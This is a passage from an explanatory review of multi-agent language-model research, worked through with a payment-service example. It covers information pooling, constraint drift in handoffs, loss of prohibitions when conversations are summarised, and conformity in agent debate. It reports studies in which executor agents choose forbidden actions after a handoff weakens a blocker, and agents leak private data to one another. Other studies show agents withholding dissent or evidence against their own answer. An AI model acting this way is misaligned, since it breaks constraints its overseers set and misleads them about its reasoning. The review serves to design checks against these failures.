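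These gains may overstate the benefit. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks but 17.3% on these 18, so it had less room to improve on the others. Li and colleagues also told the agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from listing facts.

Evidence on whether people decide better when they share private information is mixed. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals their own set of facts and then the record of a discussion in which the group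 had exchanged everything, but the participants still hardly ever found the right answer.

A large experiment with an AI facilitator also found that people often fail to use what they hear. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five people chose among three fictional cities for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds, mostly to draw out quiet members and keep track of pros and cons. On average, these groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Yet 23% of the facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the facilitated groups had added up the good and bad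 points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city.

Language-model agents seem to need less help than people in using facts, at least when the facts are few and clearly stated. Organisations that put people and agents in the same discussion cannot assume that disclosing the facts will be enough.

### Verdicts, facts and long documents

An agent can speak up and still leave out what the others need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. The agents need to share the types to find out whether the connectors match, because their estimates would be 50% either way.

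Chu and Shen measure what such estimates lose with log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens. They take the lowest expected loss achievable from the agents' exact probability reports, *R*\*(*P*\*), and subtract the lowest achievable from the underlying facts, *R*\*(*U*):

Δ = *R*\*(*P*\*) − *R*\*(*U*)

For the connectors, the reports leave a loss of log 2, or one bit, and the facts leave none. In a longer version that also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 of 60 orders, while passing on the specifications did so for all 60.

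The payment service's budget has the same property. The cost agent can truthfully report that it could accept two regions, private access, or dedicated inspection on its own, but the other agents need the actual figures to know that it must reject the combination of all three.

Agents may also fail to find the relevant fact in their own documents. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) builds problems from contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, it identifies a set of facts that are each necessary and together sufficient to settle the answer. Across eight models, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when these facts were split among several agents instead of all given to one. It fell by another 19.9 points when each agent had to find its facts in the source material. An agent with a long security handbook faces both problems, since it holds only some of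 the facts and must find them in the handbook.

Agents also failed more often when their messages had to be very short. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

### Getting the facts to the agent that decides

One way to avoid missing facts is to control which facts each agent receives. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested this with 16 clue cards that jointly identified one of 12 answers. Each agent copied its cards into a shared table, software checked the entries against the cards, and a final agent chose an answer. With three agents holding two cards each, accuracy was 26%, and the table never narrowed the answers to one. With four cards each, accuracy was 96%. With four agents whose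 cards covered all 16 clues, it was 100%. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) beat one with 70 billion by 58 points when only the smaller model had this arrangement, because the larger model's better reasoning could not make up for the clues it lacked.

Babu and colleagues instead use software to choose who speaks next as the discussion unfolds. After each message, every agent estimates how likely each option is to be right. The software measures, among other things, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message contained anything new and whether the group has become confident without new evidence. Based on these measures, it makes one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's to challenge the leading answer or to explain a disagreement, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least to provide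 new evidence or to contribute to the discussion.

A version with fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Removing the request sent to quiet agents hurt accuracy most. However, the two averages may cover different sets of tasks, because the new method's scores are all consistent with fractions of 45, while the fixed-order scores are consistent with 65 tasks run three times. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it tries out every possible request before sending one.

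A coordinator that asks questions can narrow the discussion too much. In Park and colleagues' finance problems, a coordinator did worse than a fixed speaking order, especially when one agent held nearly all the important facts. The coordinator often asked that agent for only part of what it knew. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra loss.

### Listing every hard constraint first

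An organisation could require every agent to list its hard constraints before any agent proposes a configuration. This works in the payment service because the three lists together leave only the feasible configuration. HiddenBench suggests that software should enforce this step, since GPT-4.1 agents still often failed when merely instructed to share everything.

But an agent can list only the constraints it recognises as relevant. Suppose Security's handbook also allows payment traffic through shared inspection equipment only if every other service on that equipment meets the same security standard. Nobody has proposed shared inspection yet, so Security leaves this rule off its list. Networking knows that an old marketing website uses the equipment and falls short of the standard, but it has no reason to mention the website. Based on their lists, all three agents still accept a configuration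 with two regions, private access, and shared inspection, which breaks a hard constraint. Once this rule is included, no configuration is feasible, because dedicated inspection would exceed the budget. The agents should stop and ask for a larger budget or a waiver.

Longer lists could prevent this mistake, but irrelevant material can do harm if, say, Security copies out its whole handbook or Networking lists every service on every piece of equipment. In some of Park and colleagues' tax problems, one agent held nearly all the important facts and others held none. When the agents without important facts were given source documents, their messages reduced the group's success rate from 69.9% to 21.2%, even though the important facts were still in the discussion. Deleting those messages brought the rate back to 68.9%.

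Asking about a particular proposal is often more efficient. Chu and Shen tested a similar choice with a repair manual. One agent had the manual and another had an error code, and they had to find the manual's yes-or-no answer for that code. With a limit of 64 tokens, the agents got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first sent as much of the manual as would fit, and in all 100 when the second sent the code and the first replied with the matching entry. In principle, a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries takes 64 bits to send, while asking takes six bits for the code and one for the reply.

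The advantage of asking first disappeared when Chu and Shen compressed the manual to fit within the message limit. But with 1,024 entries and a larger limit, the agent that received the whole manual answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, compared with all 25 when the agents asked first. It also answered all 25 correctly when the researchers let it reason for longer.

Like the error code, a proposed configuration can show each agent which of its rules to look up. The payment service's agents could list the constraints they already know, then check every complete proposal against their own documents before adopting it. Once shared inspection is proposed, Security can find the rule about other services and ask Networking which ones use the equipment. The agents have to repeat the check whenever the proposal changes, because different rules can apply to the new configuration. Each agent should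 also answer a broad question, such as whether the configuration breaks any rule it is responsible for. If the others ask Security only whether the inspection is strong enough, it may answer yes and never mention the marketing website's effect.

Security's search is harder than the one in the repair manual, where the code identified exactly one entry. Security has to recognise that a rule about other services applies to this one. The 19.9-point loss in Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that agents often miss such facts in long documents.

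## Constraints that lose their force when work is handed on

A constraint that every agent has accepted can still disappear before the configuration goes live. The agent that deploys the payment service will probably work from a handoff (a summary, plan or note that passes work from one agent to another) rather than read the whole negotiation. Suppose Security has stated that access must be private unless the head of security approves an exception, and that no exception exists. The coordinating agent then writes a handoff saying that the group has chosen two regions and shared inspection, that public access would save $1,000 a month, and that Security's approval can come after launch, and the deploying agent makes the service public.

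The approval had to come before launch, but the note allows it to come afterwards, so the constraint no longer rules anything out. Nobody with authority waived it, so it counts as a dropped constraint. The note might still score well on text similarity as a summary, because it mentions Security, the approval and public access.

### Mentioned but no longer binding

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is still available to the next agent from information that still restricts what that agent may do. In the paper's example, a reviewer finds that a document needs a security review before anyone sends it outside the company, and that the approval is missing. The agent writing the handoff describes the review as a formality to complete later. The agent responsible for sending the document then acknowledges that the approval is missing and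 asks to send it anyway.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on "constraint drift", a term from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) for the way a safety constraint loses its operational force as agents pass work along. A constraint has operational force when it is available at the moment of action, is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, can be compared with what the action would do, and leaves enough evidence to explain later why the action went ahead. The coordinator's note fails the first condition because the deploying agent never receives the constraint in its original form. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

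An agent can break a constraint even when it has the original text in front of it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a scripted user asked for proposals that were more novel or had more components. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, and the last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Yet many final proposals stretched or broke a constraint that the model had just restated correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, found this in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's.

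The rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, they ran from 42.1% to 98.7%, and most of the cases that Opus counted were stretches rather than clear violations. Human raters still found outright violations in 36.6% of the runs they checked where the user had pressed for changes, compared with 7.7% of single-turn runs. An organisation therefore has to compare the configuration with Security's constraint, since it learns little by asking the coordinator to repeat the constraint.

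### A reviewer, a handoff and an executor

Sun and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate what happens in the handoff. They invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs. Each task has a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids certain actions until somebody resolves it, and a fixed list of actions to choose from. An episode has three stages:

1. A reviewer reads the full record and identifies the blocker.
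2. A model writes a handoff containing some text, a recommended action and several status fields. The researchers vary the circumstances, for example by adding a deadline or an existing plan.
3. An executor receives the handoff, the goal and the possible actions, but not the full policy or the hidden record of approvals. It chooses an action.

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes and six model configurations (five models, one run both with and without extended reasoning). The reviewer correctly identified the blocker in every episode, so failure to notice it cannot explain the later losses.

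Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields, *z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*). The stop status *s* says that the action must not go ahead. The prerequisite *q* is the condition that is still unmet, the owner *o* is whoever can resolve it, and the fallback *f* is what the agent may do in the meantime. A handoff is complete if all four are recoverable from it:

C = r_s × r_q × r_o × r_f

Each *r* is 1 if the field is present and 0 if it is not, so a single missing field makes C zero. A complete handoff can still present the blocker as advice, so the researchers also scored whether each handoff kept the blocker active or deactivated it by turning it into a caveat, postponing it, omitting it or losing fields that the executor needed. They also recorded whether the executor chose a forbidden action.

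| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval for somebody later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compressed it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
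| Compressed it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs. It removed the owner in 88.9% of them and the stop status in 86.1%. But deferring ownership led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that a deferral suggests someone is handling the matter and the work can continue, whereas a compressed note contains less information.

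The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, including the direct handoffs, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, although 22.7% of its handoffs deactivated the blocker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. Reasoning did not reliably help. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 chose forbidden actions in 17.6% of episodes with reasoning and in none without it.

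These rates do not show how often real deployments go wrong. The tasks are synthetic, their permissions never change, and the researchers deliberately created the circumstances that weaken a blocker. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so once a requirement had become a caveat, an executor that ignored it was following its instructions. An organisation may well give its deploying agent similar instructions, since it will not want the agent to reopen every decision, and the wording of the handoff would then matter a great deal.

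### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested what would prevent the forbidden actions. In each condition, they ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups, for a total of 128 runs. They repaired the handoff in some conditions, and in others left the handoff unchanged but changed what the executor had to check.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
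|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restored all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Restored all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Restored all except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| Asked the executor to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Required the executor to have explicit authorisation | 85.9% | 0.0% |

Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, so some of the improvement may come from executors following the new recommendation. Another test, with 64 newly written handoffs per condition, avoids this problem. Adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. Telling the executor that an approval is missing does little unless the handoff also makes clear that the work must stop.

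The authorisation checks worked almost as well as a full repair, but they did not change the handoffs, and the blocker was still deactivated in 95.3% of them. An evaluator who looked only at the final actions would have seen almost no difference between the two remedies, but the difference matters when another agent uses the same handoff. Suppose the payment service's deploying agent checks for an exception, finds none and keeps access private. The configuration is correct, but the note still permits approval after launch. A month later, an agent that is connecting a business partner to the service reads the note, does not check for an exception and opens public access. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of how coding agents continue from summaries, points out that an agent similarly has little reason to look for information if it does not know that a summary left it out.

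Li and colleagues found a similar gap between final outputs and the steps that led to them in their work on constraint drift. They replayed 4,979 records of agents handling private information in settings such as healthcare and finance. Filtering the final answers cut the share that leaked private information from 27.2% to 2.9%. But in 68.8% of the records, the agents had already shared private information with one another, which the filter did not prevent.

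### Security's constraint as a sentence and as a record

The four fields can also express Security's constraint on access. The table shows it as a sentence and as a record, with an invented but plausible summary of each.

| | Original | After a summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Sentence** | Access must be private unless the head of security approves an exception, and no exception exists. | Security would like private access; an exception is pending. |
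| **Record: stop status** | Do not make the service public. | No public access. |
| **Record: prerequisite** | A written exception, not granted. | Exception: none. |
| **Record: owner** | The head of security. | Head of security. |
| **Record: fallback** | Two regions, private access, shared inspection. | *(missing)* |

The shortened sentence permits the $7,500 configuration with public access, even though it covers the same topic as the original. The shortened record still forbids that configuration, although it has lost its fallback. Software can also detect an empty field and return the handoff to its author, but recognizing that "must" has become "would like" requires judgment.

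The record can still be damaged. If the summary dropped the stop status instead, the deploying agent would learn only that no exception exists and that the head of security handles exceptions, which it could mistake for unfinished paperwork. An agent could also fill the status field with something weaker, such as "advisory".

The word "pending" in the shortened sentence is a different kind of error, because it implies that someone has requested an exception when nobody has. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies policy statements that appear in agents' summaries without support in the original record. It includes a template that could discourage such inventions, with separate headings for rules and approvals. Under approvals, the agent must give the exact answer it received or write "none".

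### Facts survive better than limits on their use

Security's constraint may be especially vulnerable because it restricts what others can do. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in which agents pass on facts together with limits on their use. In one, the next agent needs to know that somebody is unavailable, but must not mention the appointment with an immigration lawyer that is the reason. A judge model scored each limit 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if the handoff paraphrased it, 0.35 if the handoff weakened it and 0 if it was gone. The researchers compared four kinds of handoff:

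| Kind of handoff | Limits kept, GPT-5-mini | Limits kept, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a summary | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| An agent forwards the transcript to a summariser | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| An agent retrieves the conversation from shared memory | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| An agent writes a report for the final audience | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The four kinds of information scored about the same when the agents had enough space. When Wang and colleagues allowed only one sentence of 25 words, the average score for limits fell to 0.69 with GPT-5-mini and 0.58 with DeepSeek, while the facts scored at least 0.97 in every case. Across three models, between 25% and 39% of the limits disappeared completely, but none of the facts did. Labelling the limits as instructions rather than context made no consistent difference.

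The wording of a limit affected whether the next agent obeyed it. When the handoff contained a sensitive fact and no limit, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 tests. Adding "use discretion" only reduced this to 35. "Please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6, and stating that the fact was confidential reduced it to 2. Even a polite request worked fairly well if it made clear what the agent should avoid doing. A note asking the deploying agent to "be careful with access" would therefore probably not protect the payment service.

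Summaries of real work show a similar pattern. When coding agents run out of space, they routinely replace a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

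Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary focuses on the information required to continue the task, and the task can continue without the prohibitions. An agent can also recover some lost requirements from files it has already written, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation. In the payment service, the requirement for two regions describes something to build, so it may survive better than the ban on public access.

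### Summaries of summaries

The losses grow when agents summarise repeatedly. Salle and colleagues also tested agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules, which barred them from copying the original, using the internet or basing their work on the original code. The average number of rules missing rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth, because each new summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost some of them. This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

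Compacting more often barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the scores could not be used to detect that rules were disappearing. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why they started.

If most of the damage comes from summarising summaries, an agent can avoid it by returning to the original record each time. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules players had to discover. Eight agents each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. They did worse than a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

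Liu then let each writer consult the full record of earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the ten games with the largest losses for each model, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a structured list of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help.

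Liu's agents had to work out the rules themselves, whereas Security has its constraint from the start. The remedy should still suit the payment service, because the original constraints are short and easy to store. The coordinator can copy them into every new handoff instead of relying on the previous one.

### Structured handoffs that software can check

Storing constraints in fields helps only if the fields are correct. Wang and colleagues tested a record in which every fact came with a list of the audiences allowed to see it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek never revealed the sensitive fact in 48 tests each. With reversed lists, they revealed it in 44 and 38 tests, about as often as with no limit. The researchers had prepared the correct lists. When the models had to write a structured handoff themselves, GPT-5-mini kept slightly fewer constraints than in ordinary prose, and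 DeepSeek kept slightly more.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested structured handoffs on a problem much like the payment service. Each user request covers three settings and contains two hard constraints, along with preferences and irrelevant material. Only one agent, the orchestrator, reads the request. It writes a handoff for two workers and a merger. The workers propose values for different settings, and the merger chooses the final configuration. At least one of the hard constraints involves settings from both workers, so neither can satisfy it alone.

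In the most elaborate version, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and adds a condition that software can evaluate. For Security, the condition would be that access equals private and inspection does not equal none. The software checks the merger's choice against every condition, allows one correction, and refuses the configuration if it still fails. Qwen3-8B, a small model, produced these results on 48 tasks when nobody tampered with the messages:

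| Form of handoff | Met every constraint | Broke a constraint | Adopted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Structured list | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Structured list, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Conditions, checked by software | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Correct conditions supplied by the researchers, checked by software | 60.4% | 0.0% | 39.6% |

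The structured list did little better than free text, except when another model shortened the handoff to 120 words. The share of configurations that broke a constraint then rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with the list. The checks prevented many more violations, but mostly by refusing bad configurations. They led to few additional good ones, and over a third of the tasks ended with no configuration.

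The remaining violations came from errors in the conditions. The orchestrator correctly captured the most important constraint in only 80.9% of its handoffs, and the software could not detect when a condition was wrong. With two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, the plain structured list already led to few violations (2.8% and 8.3%). When software checked the conditions and a digital signature protected them from tampering, there were slightly more violations (11.1% and 16.7%), although Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

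The same error could affect the payment service. Suppose the orchestrator records that access must be private but omits the inspection requirement. The cheaper configuration, with two regions, private access and no inspection, would then meet every recorded condition, and the software would approve it every time. Security could prevent this by comparing the recorded condition with its own policy before the other agents rely on it.

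## Agents that give way to the majority

An accurate record of a constraint helps little if the agent responsible for that constraint stops defending it just because the other agents disagree.

Suppose the payment service's security agent asks for private access, which is a hard constraint, and dedicated inspection, which is a preference. The cost agent points out that both together, with two regions, would bring the bill to $10,000, and the security agent drops dedicated inspection. It has been persuaded by a relevant fact. The cost and networking agents then repeat that they would rather have public access, and the security agent replies that it is happy to go along with the group. This is deference, because it gave up a hard constraint without learning anything new.

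Two other kinds of change can look like giving way to the majority in a transcript. An agent may copy a single confident-sounding peer, whatever the rest of the group thinks. It may also change its answer independently of the others, since language models often answer differently when asked the same question again. Telling these apart takes controlled experiments, most of which come from research on multi-agent debate.

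### Debate and its early promise

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question independently, read one another's answers and then answer again, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote or a judge decides the final answer. The first studies, published in 2023 and 2024, reported better reasoning and factual accuracy, seemingly because agents caught one another's mistakes. But Hao, Wu and colleagues recount in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) that in later results, debate often failed to beat a single agent, and a simple vote on the first answers explained much of the gain.

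### Separating deference from other changes of answer

Hao and colleagues tested how much the other agents in a debate cause an agent to change its answer. They had five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of the questions that the researchers could follow up. Each copy answered these again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

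Hao and colleagues counted a case as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw its peers' answers without their reasoning. The first condition excludes agents that change their answers without any peer influence. The researchers counted cases separately if the agent switched only after reading its peers' reasoning.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
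|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Was stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Resisted the bare answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Never changed its answer | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Anything else | 143 | 2.8% |

Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing what the others had chosen, and a study without the control might have attributed all of these changes to peer pressure. Only 960 pass the stricter test, or 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

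Conformity corrected more answers than it made wrong. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct one with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. The switches that followed reasoning were no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors.

Hao and colleagues studied copying by giving an agent a single peer with a wrong answer, so there was no majority to follow. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, which makes the rates high. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer merely stated it and 64.8% when the peer also insisted that it was correct. A plausible but wrong argument raised this to 87.0%. Insistence had more effect on Qwen3-Plus, raising its rate from 23.4% to 37.8%, and the argument raised it to 54.4%.

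### Sycophancy among debaters and judges

Much of this research uses the word sycophancy, which originally described models agreeing too readily with their users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, applied it to agents that put harmony with other agents ahead of their task. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B to run debates between two or three agents, with and without a judge, on questions from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts and rated from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself.

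In the CommonsenseQA debates, debaters with higher sycophancy ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. For judges, the correlation between echoing and settling on a wrong answer was 0.639. These correlations are consistent with sycophancy causing errors, but they don't prove it. GPT-5-mini rated the same exchanges in which the errors occurred, and poor reasoning could produce both a bad switch and a high rating.

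Yao and colleagues also report a "disagreement collapse rate" of up to 86.4%, for pairs of Llama agents on CommonsenseQA. Among debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, this is the share that did not end with every agent right. It includes debates in which the correct agent kept its answer to the end but failed to convince the other, so it is not a rate of deference.

In another test, Yao and colleagues gave each debater one of eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" that argues independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement. The worst teams usually consisted of very agreeable debaters, while many of the best mixed the two types. The choice of personas changed accuracy by up to 5.9 percentage points. Changing the judge's persona made little difference.

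### Agents that yield without being persuaded

An agent that joins the majority may have changed only its stated answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence of this inside four models with openly available weights. Each question required an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must identify the country as Spain before it can answer Madrid. Each model answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

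Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens just as the model began its second answer. The lens translates activity in the network's intermediate layers into words the model is poised to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 candidate words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated step, so a score of 0 means no trace beyond chance. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

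| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of the original step, visible | Trace of the original step, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Agents that gave in still represented the step that led to their original answer, although Llama barely did so when it could see that answer. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, because a model could work out the step again from the question while stating something else. Artificially strengthening the representation brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated word, but had no effect on the other two models.

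Agents can therefore appear to agree more than they do. But when copies of each model debated freely, a majority vote on their stated answers was at least as accurate after the first exchange as a majority vote on answers inferred from their internal activity.

### The critical rate of withheld dissent

If agents keep their disagreement to themselves, a group may never recover from a mistaken majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, describe this with three quantities:

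- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent facing a majority against it states the majority's answer.
- *a* is the chance that an agent which does so also adopts that answer privately.
- γ is the net correction rate: how readily agents that see open disagreement move to the right answer, minus how readily they move away from it.

Suppose that nearly every agent is wrong and only a few are right. In each round, the correct minority is multiplied by

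Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The minority shrinks by *ca* as its members adopt the majority's answer, and grows by (1 − *c*)γ as those who speak up win others over. It grows overall only if the withholding rate is below a critical value:

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

With γ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the critical rate is about 55%. If agents were less inclined to adopt what they had said publicly, with *a* at 0.2, the group could recover with dissenters keeping quiet up to 75% of the time.

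Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in groups of four or five. After each public answer, they separately asked the agent for an answer that nobody else would see. Discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate rose above its critical rate. This held on the researchers' own hidden-profile task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on a fourth test. Agents withheld less when told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more when told that the team valued cohesion.

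Mansuri and colleagues then controlled the agents' public answers in four of the models. When software made every agent state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When software published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

In all six models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, reasoning reduced the gain from discussion and left agents at least as ready to adopt the majority's answer privately. On the researchers' own task, reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it.

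The estimated withholding rate includes agents that moved to the majority after seeing new evidence, so it does not measure deference alone. The formula predicts too few recoveries because it omits the possibility that a decisive private fact is revealed. The threshold appears only when each agent can see at least three others, so it does not strictly apply to the payment service, which has three agents.

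### When discussion is worth its cost

In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which agents revise their answers without seeing each other's and then vote. Each team consisted of ten copies of a small model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was never significantly more accurate. On 1,017 difficult arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with debate and 61.0% with self-correction. It scored 63.2% when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, so reading their peers' reasoning about the same problem apparently didn't help. The worst result was for Ministral-3-8B, which scored 20.7% with debate and 48.3% with self-correction on 100 of these problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant difference.

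Agents in these debates gave the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. The figure includes both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't separate harmful conformity from sensible agreement.

Hao and colleagues found a tie between the two methods with a larger model. Their figures for all 4,900 questions show what each additional step buys:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
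|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Five agents vote | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Five agents revise alone, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Five agents see one another's answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Five agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Some evidence favors debate. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compared debate with revising alone, starting three copies of a model from the same first answers in both conditions. Across 12 settings, revising alone was 1.44 to 4.81 percentage points less accurate than debate when a tied vote counted as wrong. When a tie instead received the expected score of a random choice among the tied answers, revising alone ranged from 1.62 points less accurate to 0.38 points more accurate. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from breaking ties. A group that must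 adopt one configuration needs to break ties, but a fixed rule could do so with less computation.

The agents in each of these teams were identical and had the same information, so they had no facts to exchange. New evidence can help far more than extra discussion. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues report that letting agents retrieve documents cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Specialists are more like agents with new documents than like extra copies, because each has requirements the others haven't seen. They need to exchange those requirements, but the debate results give them little reason to keep arguing afterwards.

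### One case of sycophancy in 3,211 failures

Pitre and colleagues also classified what went wrong in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A debate could receive several labels. They assigned sycophancy to only one debate, so deference looks negligible by this count. They found low-signal contributions, in which an agent added little or repeated the others, in 186 debates, and reasoning or evidence that the agents ignored or barely challenged in 156.

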